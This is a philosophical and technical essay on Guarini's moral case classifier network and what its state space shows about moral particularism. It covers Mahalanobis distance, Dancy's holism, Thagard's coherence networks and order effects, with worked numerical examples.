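Guarini wanted to know whether a case could resemble the permissible cases even though the network classifies it as impermissible. This requires measuring the distance from one point to a group of points. The simplest measure, the straight-line distance to the group's mean, ignores the group's shape. If the group is long and thin, a point some distance from the mean may fit in well if it lies along the group's length, but not if it lies the same distance to the side.

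Guarini used a measure named after the statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis, which takes the shape into account:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean and $\Sigma$ is its covariance matrix, a table of how much the group varies in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. If the dimensions vary independently, the formula divides the distance along each axis by the group's standard deviation on that axis, a measure of its typical spread, and combines the results as in Pythagoras' theorem.

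Suppose there are only two dimensions. The permissible cases have a mean of (−3, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 horizontally and 3 vertically. The impermissible cases have a mean of (3, 0) and a standard deviation of 1 in both directions. A new case lies at (1, 6).

| Group | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible | √(4² + 6²) = 7.2 | √((4/1)² + (6/3)²) = 4.5 |
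| Impermissible | √(2² + 6²) = 6.3 | √((2/1)² + (6/1)²) = 6.3 |

The new case is nearer to the impermissible group by straight-line distance. It is nearer to the permissible group by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for each group's spread, because permissible cases often lie far above or below their mean and impermissible cases rarely do.

### A killing that resembles the permissible cases

Guarini was most interested in the case where Jill kills Jack in the difficult pregnancy. The considerations in favour of the killing are freedom from a burden, from nine months in bed and from an invasion of privacy. The network classified the case as impermissible, and it lay on the impermissible side of the first component. But by Mahalanobis distance it was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones.

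In Guarini's plots, Jill's killing of Jack lies at a Mahalanobis distance of about 6 from the mean of the permissible group. The average squared distance of a group's members from their own mean is about equal to the number of dimensions. If Guarini used all 24 dimensions, a typical permissible case is about √24 = 4.9 from the mean, so Jill's killing of Jack would be only somewhat farther out. In the plot of the impermissible cases, it is at the far right, among the least typical members of its own group.

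Guarini attributes this to the network's two layers of weights. The weights leading into the hidden units determine where a case lies in the state space. He suggests that at this stage killing counts against the action and freedom from a burden counts in its favour, but the freedom outweighs the killing. The weights from the hidden units to the output keep both directions but change the amounts, so the killing outweighs the freedom in the final verdict.

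This explanation is possible, but the two-dimensional example suggests a simpler one. Suppose the output unit in that example uses only horizontal position and classifies everything left of zero as permissible. It then classifies the new case, at 1, as impermissible, although the case's Mahalanobis distance puts it with the permissible cases. The output weights haven't changed the balance between any features. The two results differ because the verdict depends on one direction, while the distance depends on all directions and on the shapes of the groups.

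Something similar could be true of the MCC. Jill's case is already on the impermissible side of the hidden layer's first component, before the output weights are applied. By that measure, the killing outweighs the freedom in both layers. So whether the freedom outweighs the killing in the hidden layer depends on the measure used, and Guarini can explain what he found without assuming that the weighting changes between layers.

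Mahalanobis distance can also be unreliable in a space this large. The covariance matrix for 24 dimensions contains 300 different numbers, and Guarini had to estimate them for each group from only part of his 326 cases. Because the formula divides by the spread, it gives heavy weight to directions in which a group barely varies, even those that hardly affect the network's verdicts. Recomputing the distances with only the first few components would show whether the result depends on these directions.

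### Did the training set cause it?

In his longer paper, in *Topoi*, Guarini rejects the objection that the result might reflect how often certain phrases appeared with each verdict in training. The training set and the test set each contain equal numbers of killings and cases of allowing to die that bring freedom from an imposed burden. If only frequency mattered, he argues, that freedom should not move a killing towards either side.

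In the companion paper, however, Guarini says that Jill's case ended up near the permissible ones because the training set included many cases with the same three favourable components, and many of those cases were permissible.

The two statements are compatible if they are about different phrases. The matching numbers are for freedom from an imposed burden, and they don't show whether privacy and the nine months in bed appeared equally often with each verdict. If those two phrases appeared mostly in permissible cases, they could have moved Jill's case by themselves. The *Topoi* paper describes its example only as a killing to be free of an imposed burden. If it is the same case, as seems likely, three favourable components pulled it towards the permissible group, and the result doesn't show how much of the pull came from the burden.

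Equal numbers of each kind of case also don't guarantee equal influence, because larger errors produce larger corrections. Killing is already enough to produce the verdict "impermissible", so the killing cases do little to change the weight on freedom. Unless allowing to die is permissible by default, the network needs freedom to reach the verdict "permissible" in the other cases, so training will leave freedom counting in favour of permissibility.

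This would support Guarini's main claim about the network. It would explain how freedom from a burden came to count in favour of an action, but it would not show that it doesn't count. To find out how much the particular training set contributed, an experimenter could balance the verdicts for all three favourable phrases, train several new networks and see whether Jill's case still lies nearer the permissible group.

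### Do killing and freedom count separately?

Guarini considers three ways in which killing and freedom from a burden might combine. Killing might count in favour of the action and freedom against it, or the other way round, or the two might have an effect only together. The network's classification of a killing with no stated motive or consequence makes it hard to maintain that killing generally counts in favour of an action.

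To assess the effect of the freedom, he relied on the test with a blank in place of the verb, where the output was "permissible". If the blank is neutral, the freedom counts in favour of permissibility and the killing counts against it. One passage in the *Topoi* paper says the combined case is also permissible, but this seems to be a slip, since the rest of the paper and its companion say it is impermissible.

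These tests examine killing and freedom separately. Guarini acknowledges that the two features could still form an indivisible unit when they occur together, even if each makes its own contribution when it occurs alone. He calls this view ultra holism and uses the state space to argue against it. If killing to be free of a burden worked as a single unit, it would be hard to explain why adding killing reliably moves cases to the right and adding freedom moves them to the left, or why this killing lies closer to the permissible cases than to killings for money or revenge.

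He also argues more generally that two cases are similar overall because they share some features and differ in others. If each case were an indivisible whole, cases would have no features to share, and an ultra holist could at best offer a space where every case is equally far from every other, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. A learner with such a space would have no basis for judging a new case.

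The argument is persuasive as a point about learning, and Guarini's evidence for it is that the same feature tends to move cases the same way whatever else they contain. Unequal distances in the MCC are not evidence for it, because a space with 24 dimensions can hold at most 25 points that are all the same straight-line distance apart. With 326 cases, some distances would have to differ even if the network had memorised each case separately.

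"Tends to" is too vague to separate the remaining views, but matched pairs of cases would give a precise answer. Let $z$ be the position on the first component. The effect of adding freedom to a killing and to an allowing to die is

$$\Delta_K = z(\text{kills, freedom}) - z(\text{kills}), \qquad \Delta_A = z(\text{allows to die, freedom}) - z(\text{allows to die})$$

If the two differences are equal, freedom makes a fixed contribution, as a strict atomist would expect. If they have the same sign but different sizes, freedom meets Guarini's weaker contributory standard. If they have opposite signs, killing reverses the direction of freedom's effect. Each of the fourteen motives and consequences can be added to 368 shorter cases that contain at most two of the others, so an experimenter could run this comparison thousands of times with a network that is already trained.

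### What subcase training contributes

The way Guarini trained the network may explain much of this order. Subcase training supplies a new target as each motive or consequence is added, so it trains the network directly on how each added phrase affects the verdict. One would expect such training to produce a state space in which each phrase moves a case to the left or right.

The recurrent design also makes this more likely. When the network reads "kills", it has not yet received any motive or consequence, so it must store the killing in a form that it can later combine with any of them. This constraint would be weaker in a network that received the whole case at once.

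This doesn't make ultra holism a better description of the MCC, but it limits what the MCC can contribute to the dispute with Dancy, who asked whether someone could learn from cases without relying on general contributions. A network that was taught the effects of single phrases can hardly show that every learner has to learn them. Guarini got straight training to work for some networks, so their state spaces could be compared with those of subcase-trained networks on the same cases. If killing and freedom still moved cases in consistent directions in the straight-trained networks, that would be much stronger evidence that learning from cases relies on general contributions.

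### What Dancy could reply

Extreme holism, which is less radical than ultra holism, holds that killing and freedom can each count for or against an action in a particular case, but that neither has any direction outside that case. An extreme holist might answer Guarini's lookup-table objection that the learner can use similarities to earlier cases. Guarini replies that those similarities depend on which way each feature counted, so using them means carrying a feature's direction over from an old case to a new one. That amounts to giving the feature a default direction, which extreme holism rules out.

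Driving on the left is a counterexample to this argument, at least if the argument is meant to apply to learning in general. Keeping left has no default direction, since it is correct in Britain and wrong in France. Someone who learned this by driving in both countries during the day could still judge a case of driving at night. They would use what they had learned about how one feature depends on another, and wouldn't need a default. Guarini could reply that this dependence is short enough to state as a rule, but he would then be defending generalism on different grounds.

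Dancy's own moderate holism accepts that features have default directions. He treats the need for an explanation as the sign that a feature has departed from its default. Guarini tests this with the cave example, in which the people inside escape by killing the man stuck in the exit, wounding him or asking him to exert himself.

The killing seems more similar to the wounding than to the request. According to Guarini, this is because killing and wounding both count against the action, even if saving everyone outweighs them, whereas nothing counts against asking. If saving lives had reduced the contribution of killing to zero, nothing would count against the killing either, and it would be hard to say why it seems so different from the request. In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, he had already questioned whether Dancy could explain why similarity between cases comes in degrees.

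Guarini then uses the example to challenge Dancy's test. When he tells colleagues that the killing in the cave still counts against the action, they often ask him to explain why. A feature can therefore need explaining whether it keeps or loses its default direction.

Dancy could answer that the colleagues want evidence that the killing still counts, while his test is about why a feature counts as it does. Someone may need evidence that a clock is right without needing a special explanation of why it is. Dancy could also accept everything Guarini says about the cave, because moderate holism allows features to change direction but doesn't require it in every difficult case. Guarini grants that a moderate holist can say the killing keeps its default direction.

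Guarini's and Dancy's views are closer than their labels suggest. *A particularistic moral mind* (Marrone, 2021) quotes Dancy's definition of atomism as the view that a reason must "retain the same polarity" in every case. This requirement doesn't cover amounts, so a standard with a fixed direction and a variable amount would count as atomist. But Guarini also allows disablers, which stop a feature from counting at all, and Dancy's definition of holism includes that possibility.

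Guarini and Dancy disagree mainly about whether anyone could list the conditions under which a feature counts, in a form short enough to use in reasoning. Guarini's standards require such a list, at least for enablers and disablers, and Dancy thinks there is none. The MCC can't be used to settle this because its vocabulary is so small that any list of exceptions would be fairly short. Guarini also describes a possible state space with strong general tendencies that a learner could not do without, but whose exceptions nobody could list in ordinary language. He thinks this would be a position between particularism and generalism, but sees no reason to believe it is true of the MCC.

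### Can a distance represent moral similarity?

All of this assumes that distance in a state space is a reasonable measure of similarity. *Churchland on Connectionism* (Laakso and Cottrell, 2012) examines Churchland's use of such spaces. Guarini draws from it the objection that there are many possible metrics, often with no obvious reason to prefer one, and he accepts the point. He knows of no research on which metric fits people's judgements of moral cases. He chose Mahalanobis distance partly because it doesn't require the cases to be normally distributed, and he is willing to switch if another metric proves better.

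His defence is that contributory standards are compatible with many metrics. That holds for the general claim that features pull cases in particular directions. It doesn't hold for the finding about Jill's case, because changing the metric can change which group a case is closer to, as the two-dimensional example shows. It would be easy to report the case's distances by several metrics and see how much the finding depends on the choice.

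Another difficulty is that two equally accurate networks can have different state spaces, as Guarini, Chauvin and Gorman found in *Reflections on Neurocomputational Reliabilism* (2011). They trained networks with 60 hidden units to classify photographs of faces as male or female. Two networks, each trained on about half of the 89 images, classified about 89% of the remaining faces correctly but grouped the faces differently. Training on different images could explain some of that difference, but two further networks, trained on all 89 images starting from different random weights, classified every face correctly and still grouped them differently.

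Guarini and colleagues used cluster plots to compare the networks. These plots pair each face with its nearest neighbour, average the pair, and repeat with the averages. Small changes in distance can alter which faces pair up first, so the plots may exaggerate the differences between networks. For the MCC, it would be better to compare the distances themselves. An experimenter could calculate how closely the distances between all 52,975 pairs of the 326 cases in one trained network correlate with those in another. If the correlation were low, we could infer little about moral similarity in general from the position of Jill's case in a single network.

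The cognitive psychologists Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993) raise a different worry in *Respects for Similarity*. They argue that similarity is a useful concept only if one can specify the respects in which things are similar. Without some restriction, any two things are similar in infinitely many ways. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* gives the example that the agents in any two cases are alike in not being identical to one fish, or to two fish, and so on. The MCC avoids this problem only because Guarini chose the 18 phrases.

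Guarini attributes to Arthur Markman and Dedre Gentner the related objection that a single overall distance hides how two things are alike and different. He replies that two cases in a state space can also be compared on each component, and freedom from a burden is prominent on the fifth. The information is therefore available, but it isn't easy to read, because self-defence and two other favourable considerations also raise a case's score on that component.

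Relations are harder to represent in a state space. Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Structural Alignment during Similarity Comparisons*, propose that people compare things by matching their relational structure. A guard who lies to free a prisoner resembles a child who breaks a window to free a dog, because each does something normally wrong as a means of freeing another. Guarini suggests that a state space could represent such structure with subspaces inside subspaces. That may be possible, but a state space can't separate cases with identical inputs, and the MCC's input phrases never indicate whether a death was a means or a side effect.

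Markman and Gentner (2004), in *Nonintentional Similarity Processing*, argue that people detect some similarities automatically, and that these similarities affect their thinking whether they intend it or not. This fits one of Guarini's suggestions, that a network like the MCC could model a quick, unreflective sense of which cases are alike.

Similarity can also have a direction. Calling a surgeon a butcher is an insult, but calling a butcher a surgeon is a compliment. The distance between two points, however, is the same in both directions. Guarini responds that other facts can supply the direction, such as which of the two cases people already agree about. Distance would then be only one part of an account of moral analogy.

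Guarini's most difficult example concerns similarities that a description doesn't mention. "Jack rapes Jill" and "Huey enslaves Dewey" share no surface features, but both violate autonomy. Someone who learns the concept of autonomy may suddenly see the two as alike. The MCC would need a vector for autonomy, new descriptions and more training, which is normally gradual. Guarini sketches a separate system that would infer unstated features and pass them to the classifier, but he calls the proposal too simple.

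### Changing a representation instead of plotting it

A plot can show that cases with a feature lie in a certain region, but not that the network uses this fact to reach its verdicts. Researchers who study large neural networks now often test whether it does by altering the activations along one direction, leaving everything else unchanged, and observing the effect on the output.

For the last step of a case, the MCC is so simple that its weights already provide the answer. Moving the hidden state by an amount $\alpha$ along component $k$ changes the score by

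$$\Delta S = \alpha\,(v \cdot u_k)$$

where $v$ is the list of output weights. If $v \cdot u_5$ is close to zero, then the height of Guarini's cones makes almost no difference to the verdict, however neatly it tracks freedom from a burden.

A probe would test ultra holism better. Using only cases without freedom from a burden, the experimenter would find the direction that best separates killing from allowing to die. They would then check whether it also separates the two actions in cases with that freedom. If it does, the network represents killing the same way in both kinds of case. If $v \cdot u$ is also clearly negative, where $u$ is this direction pointing towards killing, that representation counts against the action in the final verdict. If killing had merged with the freedom into an indivisible whole, the direction should fail this test.

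Intervening earlier in the case would show how features affect one another. After "Jill kills Jack", the experimenter could reduce the context units' activity along the killing direction in small steps, then present the phrase about freedom and record how far it moves the score. Changing only this direction keeps the rest of the case in place, whereas replacing all 24 values would turn it into a different case, because the context units are the network's only memory. If the phrase moved the score further as activity along the killing direction fell, killing would be weakening the effect of freedom, which is the kind of interaction that Guarini had not yet analysed. The altered state might be unlike any that training had produced, so the experimenter would also need to check that changes of the same size in random directions did not have the same effect.

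## How a verdict could be revised

An experimenter can change the MCC's verdict on a case by altering its hidden units, whereas people can change their own verdicts, sometimes just by hearing about a second case. Suppose someone who opposes abortion after rape hears about Thomson's violinist, agrees that they would be free to disconnect themselves, and can't find a difference between the cases that would justify opposite verdicts. Some people in this position give up their view on abortion. Guarini describes this change in three stages, in which the person gives the two cases different verdicts at time t0, recognises a similarity at t1, and reaches a new verdict at t2.

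In the case of the broken promise that saved a life, every change of mind followed a new fact about the promise. The MCC can handle this kind of reversal because each new phrase changes its input. The violinist example, by contrast, adds no new fact about the pregnancy, so the description at t2 is word for word the same as at t0.

A trained classifier therefore can't make this revision. With fixed weights, the same phrases from the same starting state always give the same output. An experimenter can run the violinist case between two runs of the original case, and the network will output "permissible" for it, but this doesn't change the weights. Joining the two cases into one long sequence wouldn't help. The MCC was trained on one case at a time and has no phrase for "compare this with that", so it would process the pair as a single odd case with two actions.

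The trainer could resume training with the target for the abortion case changed from −1 to 1. But the trainer would then have done the moral reasoning, since the new target is the conclusion of Thomson's argument. The change would also affect other verdicts. In the adding program that scored killing at −4 and freedom from a burden at +1, a killing that brings such freedom totals −3. Raising freedom to +4.5 makes it permissible, at +0.5. It also makes it permissible to let someone die out of revenge if freedom results, because that total rises from −1 to +2.5. People persuaded by Thomson's violinist argument did not mean to accept that second verdict. A hidden unit that responds only to killing and freedom together could confine the change, but altering one target would do little to make training use such a unit.

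### Contrast cases

Philosophers often test a verdict with a contrast case, which differs from the disputed case in as few respects as possible. In his earliest work on these networks, Guarini considered this method as a way to test and revise verdicts.

His vocabulary suits the method well. "Jill kills Jack, freedom from imposed burden results" and "Jill allows to die Jack, freedom from imposed burden results" differ only in the action, and the intended verdicts are opposite. Anyone who holds both verdicts must say that the difference between killing and allowing to die explains why they differ. If the result is revenge instead of freedom, both actions are impermissible, so the same difference leaves the verdict unchanged. One possible explanation is that revenge is bad enough to make either action impermissible. Someone who finds that explanation weak has a reason to reconsider the first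 pair, although the method doesn't determine which of its two verdicts to give up.

A system that revised its verdicts like this would need to find a suitable second case, keep both verdicts available, identify the difference between the cases and judge whether it justifies the verdicts. The MCC only produces the verdicts, so it isn't surprising that Guarini found in 2006 that reclassification was harder than classification. Wallach reports that the early network, which had 22 training cases and 38 others, "showed no aptitude for the reassembly of cases". It could not derive a principle or give a rationale for its verdicts, and Guarini thought that fuller artificial moral agents would need to do so.

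Perhaps people can learn verdicts without principles but need something like a principle, such as "killing is worse than allowing to die", to defend or revise one. That could be a problem for Dancy, though he could answer that a person may notice what matters in one pair of cases without extending it to others. The early network's failure to compare cases doesn't settle the disagreement. Nobody designed it to make that comparison, so its failure is weak evidence about what comparison requires.

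### A misfit as a prompt to think again

By 2013 Guarini had a suggestion about what might set off a revision. The MCC classified one killing as impermissible but placed it nearer to the permissible cases. Guarini proposes that a separate, higher-level process could read the hidden units, detect such a mismatch and make the case a candidate for revision. He did not build this process, but its first step is easy to write down:

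$$m = D_{\text{same verdict}} - D_{\text{opposite verdict}}$$

Here $D$ is the case's distance from the group of cases that share its verdict, or from the group with the opposite verdict. If $m$ is above zero, the case is a misfit. Guarini suggests that misfits may help explain which people are open to changing their minds, and about which cases.

They may also explain the direction of the change. Similarity alone would equally support the conclusion that you must stay connected to the violinist. Guarini argues that a person might keep the verdict that fits those on nearby cases and change the one that doesn't. If abortion after rape is classified as impermissible but lies among permissible cases, including the violinist, the person reasons from the violinist to abortion and concludes that abortion is permissible too. If the verdict on the violinist were the one that didn't fit, the person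 could reason from abortion to the violinist. Guarini adds that in an argument between two people, the most persuasive comparison may be with a case close to those the listener already permits.

The proposal has a gap, though, because Guarini measured how far the killing was from the permissible cases as a group, while Thomson's argument depends on the killing's similarity to one of them. A case can lie near the middle of a group and still be far from a particular member. The process would also need to produce few false alarms. If dozens of the 326 cases turned out to be misfits, including killings on which no sensible person would reconsider the verdict, a high $m$ would be useless as a prompt to reconsider. Guarini discusses only one, so a count over all 326 would be a good start. Researchers could then collect verdicts and similarity ratings from people, identify each person's misfits,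 and see whether those are the verdicts that later arguments change.

Finding a misfit also doesn't oblige anyone to change a verdict. Someone can permit disconnection from the violinist and forbid abortion without contradiction. According to Guarini, people are incoherent when they accept that two cases are morally similar, treat them differently, and cite no difference that would justify this. He calls the requirement to avoid such incoherence "procedural coherence". Two people can both meet it and still disagree if one thinks the similarities outweigh the differences and the other thinks the opposite. Often someone sees no similarity at all, so the argument has to begin with whether the cases are similar.

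### Learning a new concept

People sometimes notice a similarity only after learning a new concept. Someone who has just learned about autonomy, the ability to live a self-directed life, may suddenly see rape and slavery as alike. Retraining the MCC on all its cases would be too slow to explain that suddenness, so Guarini sketches a quicker method. A separate system, which he calls a supplemental information extractor, learns to recognise violations of autonomy and adds them to the description of a case. The already trained MCC gets brief further training on a handful of cases that mention autonomy. It can then classify even an old case differently, because the extractor adds information to the description before the MCC processes it.

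Guarini says only that the brief training *might* work, and the way networks learn gives some reason to doubt it. Suppose the MCC's output for the rape case is already −0.99. Adding "violates autonomy" and training towards −1 leaves an error of only 0.01, so the weights hardly change and the network learns almost nothing about how much autonomy matters. It would learn more from a case that would otherwise be permissible, such as a doctor secretly giving a competent patient a beneficial drug that the patient has refused. Brief training on a few new cases can also damage what a network learned from the old ones, because the same weights are used for both.

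A sudden change may be easier to produce than Guarini suggests. As soon as the extractor adds the same phrase to both descriptions, the same vector passes through the same weights in both cases, which tends to move their hidden states closer together before any retraining. But any shared phrase would do this, even "happened on a Tuesday", so nothing in the network would indicate that the new similarity was a moral one.

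Most of the difficulty also now lies in the extractor, which must somehow recognise that rape and slavery both violate autonomy. Guarini himself raises two further problems. If a person witnesses an act instead of reading about it, turning the scene into a description could leave out something relevant. Information in the sketch also flows only from the extractor to the classifier, whereas in people, judging an act wrong may help them notice that it violates someone's autonomy.

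### Coherence networks

The philosopher Paul Thagard's neural networks for moral reasoning make revising a verdict much easier. Each unit stands for a whole claim, such as "capital punishment is a deterrent". Positive links join claims that support each other, and negative links join claims that conflict. In *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997) define the task as dividing the claims into accepted and rejected ones so that the satisfied links have the greatest total weight. Accepting both claims or rejecting both satisfies a positive link, while accepting only one satisfies a negative link.

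Thagard first developed the approach for scientific theories, with a program called ECHO. Guarini (2003), in *Connectionist Coherence and Moral Reasoning*, explains how it works. Each unit has an activation between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). A special unit stays at 1 throughout and has a positive link to every piece of evidence, so evidence gets a head start but can still lose. All the other units update together, over and over, until the values stop changing:

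$$a_j(t+1) = a_j(t)(1-\theta) + \begin{cases} net_j\,\big(1 - a_j(t)\big) & \text{if } net_j > 0\\ net_j\,\big(a_j(t) + 1\big) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$$net_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i(t)$$

The decay $\theta$ pulls each activation back towards zero. The factors in brackets on the right keep it between −1 and 1.

The broken promise can serve as a mixed case, with all numbers invented. "She broke a promise" supports "impermissible" with a weight of 0.1, and "breaking it saved a life" supports "permissible" with a weight of 0.3. The two verdicts conflict, so the link between them has a weight of −0.4. Each fact is linked to the special unit with a weight of 0.5, and $\theta$ is 0.1. All units except the special one start at zero.

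| Step | Broke a promise | Saved a life | Impermissible | Permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.85 | −0.08 | 0.52 |
| Settled | 0.81 | 0.88 | −0.72 | 0.85 |

At step 3, for example, the input to "permissible" is 0.3 × 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.19, so its activation becomes 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.19 × 0.85 = 0.30. The activations of both verdicts rise at first. Then "permissible" becomes more active and inhibits the other verdict until its activation falls below zero.

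Adding the later news, "many more people died because of it", with a link of 0.5 to the special unit and another of 0.5 to "impermissible", reverses the verdict without changing any existing weight or supplying a target. From the settled state, "impermissible" overtakes "permissible" after 16 steps, and the network settles with "impermissible" at 0.88 and "permissible" at −0.55.

The violinist analogy could be added in the same way, through a positive link between "you may disconnect yourself from the violinist" and "abortion after rape is permissible". Activation flows along the link in both directions, so the network might come to accept the claim about abortion or reject the one about the violinist, depending on what else is linked to each. Someone still has to notice the similarity and add the link, though ACME, a program by Thagard and the psychologist Keith Holyoak, automates part of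 this by matching the features of one case with those of another.

Thagard's *Ethical coherence* (1998) combines four kinds of coherence. Analogical coherence compares cases, deductive coherence fits principles to particular judgements, and explanatory coherence deals with factual questions such as whether executions deter crime. In deliberative coherence, which comes from Thagard and Elijah Millgram's *Inference to the Best Plan* (1995), people choose actions and goals together and can give up a goal that fits badly with the rest. Thagard's example is the punishment of Paul Bernardo, a Canadian who murdered two young women after prolonged sexual torture. Some long-standing opponents of capital punishment felt that he should be executed. In the network for such a person, that judgement conflicts with "capital punishment is wrong", which has support from "killing a defenceless victim is wrong".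 The goals of preventing serious crime and saving prison expenses favour execution.

The MCC learns its weights from verdicts but can't revise a verdict by itself. Thagard's coherence networks revise verdicts easily, but the modeller writes in every claim, link and weight, so they don't explain how a particularist could learn right from wrong.

### Guarini's objections and the case for coherence

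Guarini objects that nothing settles what the weights should be. In every historical dispute its developers modelled, ECHO used the same settings and selected the theory that scientists eventually accepted. Moral disputes seldom have an agreed winner to check the weights against. Even where people agree about old disputes, many sets of weights will fit those verdicts but give different verdicts on the next one. In the promise network, a link of 0.1 for the deaths would fit the first verdict as well as 0.5, but the total against the action would be 0.2, less than the 0.3 in favour, so the news would not outweigh the life saved. The MCC had the same problem when simple cases fixed the direction of a consideration but not its strength.

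The four kinds of coherence also need weights. A strict Kantian might give factual considerations no weight, while a utilitarian might consider nothing else. The philosopher R. M. Hare would give analogies little or no weight, because they usually rest on intuitions that he thinks we have no right to assume. Thagard replies that the extreme Kantian and utilitarian positions clash with most people's ethical judgements, and that real moral arguments mix both sorts of concern. He admits that he has no algorithm for setting the weights, but hopes that discussion will produce a common set of constraints. His reply is a reasonable answer to someone who wants to give one kind of consideration no weight, but it doesn't help two people who disagree about how much weight each kind should get.

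Guarini also points out that the result depends on how the modeller divides up the claims. If "an action is right only if it maximises happiness" shows that Jack did wrong, then so does "breaking a promise is right only if it maximises happiness", which follows from it. Adding the narrower principle gives the verdict another supporting link without strengthening the argument. Such repetition can reverse the verdict in the promise network. Before the news about the deaths, accepting "permissible" satisfies links worth 1.7, against 1.5 for "impermissible". If the modeller restates the broken promise as four claims, each with its own 0.1 link to "impermissible", then "impermissible" wins by 3.3 to 3.2. A careful modeller would avoid such an obvious repetition, but Thagard's theory needs a general rule for counting claims, and it is hard to see what that rule would be.

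Guarini's main objection is that nobody can use global coherence, the total over all of someone's beliefs, as a premise in an argument. People can't calculate it in their heads, and good moral reasoners managed without computers for centuries. He later counted a million possible comparisons of the form "this case is more similar to that one than to the other" among 100 cases. Testing even 100 such statements for consistency with a full truth table would take about 10³⁰ steps, while the universe is about 10¹⁷ seconds old.

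A full truth table is about the slowest method available, so these figures exaggerate the computational problem. If the comparisons all come from distances in one state space, they are automatically consistent and need no checking. Guarini's point about argument still holds. A lawyer can't win by announcing that a ruling raises the total coherence of the law, but it can help to show that the ruling fits better with a range of earlier decisions the court can survey. Guarini accepts this local form of coherence. He also allows that a program computing coherence might help people find relevant cases, provided the argument itself rests on specific similarities and differences.

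Thagard holds that efficient, psychologically plausible algorithms reliably come close to the most coherent division, so people could approximate it without calculating it consciously. *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence* objects that a theory on which minds maximise coherence must give them a procedure that actually does so, and that a procedure that usually comes close explains a different ability. Thagard could avoid the problem by claiming only that people approximate maximum coherence, but he would then have to say how good the approximation is and where it fails.

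Psychologists have continued to develop the approach. In *Moral judgment as reasoning by constraint satisfaction*, Holyoak and Powell (2019) respond to evidence against the view that emotion is the main driver of moral judgement. They argue that emotions interact with beliefs, values and moral principles through coherence-based reasoning that is at least partly unconscious. If they are right, Guarini's objection about access matters less to a description of how people reach verdicts. It still matters to whether coherence can justify those verdicts. Thagard wanted coherence to do this too, because he meant his models to improve human reasoning as well as describe it.

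The promise network suggests how to look for such a process in people. When the verdict changed to "impermissible", the activation of "breaking it saved a life" fell from 0.88 to 0.77, although the news about the deaths gave no reason to doubt it. The activation of "she broke a promise" rose from 0.81 to 0.85. If people reason by coherence, they should likewise become slightly less willing to accept claims against their new verdict and slightly more willing to accept claims in its favour. A program that only adds up considerations predicts no such shift.

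## Order of information and comparison with human judgement

A coherence network updates all its claims together, so the order in which the modeller lists them doesn't matter. In the MCC, each phrase acts on the state left by the earlier ones, so presenting the same facts in a different order can change the verdict.

### The same facts in two orders

The toy network with two hidden units shows how this happens. In its first version, one unit records the killing and the other records the motive, and each receives 1.5 times its own previous activation. "In self-defence" pushes the motive unit by +2, and "to make money" pushes it by −1. Suppose Jill kills Jack for both reasons.

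| Order of the motives | Unit 2 after the first motive | Unit 2 after the second | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| In self-defence, to make money | 0.964 | 0.419 | −0.435 |
| To make money, in self-defence | −0.762 | 0.695 | 0.348 |

The network classifies the killing as impermissible if money is the last motive presented and as permissible if self-defence is. This happens because the tanh function shrinks large inputs proportionally more than small ones. An input of 2 for self-defence leaves the unit at 0.964, which is multiplied by 1.5 to give 1.446 when the next motive arrives. Self-defence has then lost more than a quarter of its original effect, which it keeps in full if it comes last.

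Psychologists call it a recency effect when later information counts for more, and a primacy effect when earlier information does. Which of them a network has depends on its weights. If a unit only added, without tanh, and kept a proportion $\lambda$ of its activation at each step, two pushes $p$ and $q$ would give $\lambda p + q$ in one order and $\lambda q + p$ in the other. The difference is

$$(\lambda p + q) - (\lambda q + p) = (1-\lambda)(q-p)$$

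The later push counts for more when $\lambda$ is below 1, and the earlier one does when $\lambda$ is above 1. Order does not matter when $\lambda$ is exactly 1, and the unit is then the simple adding program.

In this network, order matters much less when the motives agree. If "to defend the innocent" replaces the money and pushes the second unit by +1, the output is 0.843 or 0.853, depending on which motive comes first. Both motives push the unit towards its upper limit, so it ends at nearly the same value either way.

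A trainer can reduce the problem by including the same case in both orders with the same verdict, but there are many orders to cover because two motives can swap places, and so can two consequences. If we count each order separately, the 1,880 cases with up to three components become 4,724. A training set of 59 cases can contain few pairs of the same case in different orders. Guarini's 2013 papers report no test of the same case in two orders.

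### Can a flaw come from a useful mechanism?

Guarini and Benko studied order effects directly in *Order Effects, Moral Cognition, and Intelligence*. Only one of their two networks was subject to order effects, and it was also the one that learned better and tolerated noise better. They accept that some order effects are a local failure of intelligence, but they hypothesize that the mechanism that makes such failures possible may also do something valuable.

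The chapter's abstract doesn't describe the two designs or give the size of the advantages. The designs could be a recurrent network like the MCC and a feedforward network that receives the whole case at once. "Noise" probably means small random errors in the numbers that represent each phrase, since the chapter cites several papers on adding such errors to a network's inputs.

The toy network gives one reason to take the hypothesis seriously. A small disturbance to the unit that records the killing shrinks to about 39% of its size at each step, as in the vanishing gradient calculation, and to about 6% after three steps. The unit keeps the record that a killing took place, but any error in the strength of that record soon fades. A unit that only added its inputs would carry the same error at full size to the end of the case. The squeezing that removes the error also weakened self-defence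 when it came first.

However, this protects the network only against errors in early phrases. A comparison of two networks also can't show that order effects and noise tolerance have a common cause, because the networks may also have differed in their number of weights or in how the modellers trained them. A more informative test would be to train several copies of one design, each on more reordered cases than the last. If the order effects disappeared and the noise tolerance stayed, order effects would not be necessary for noise tolerance. If both declined together, Guarini and Benko would have a much stronger case for a common cause.

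Even then, sensitivity to order would be a flaw, because whether Jill may kill Jack does not depend on which of her motives someone mentions first.

### Order effects in philosophers and other people

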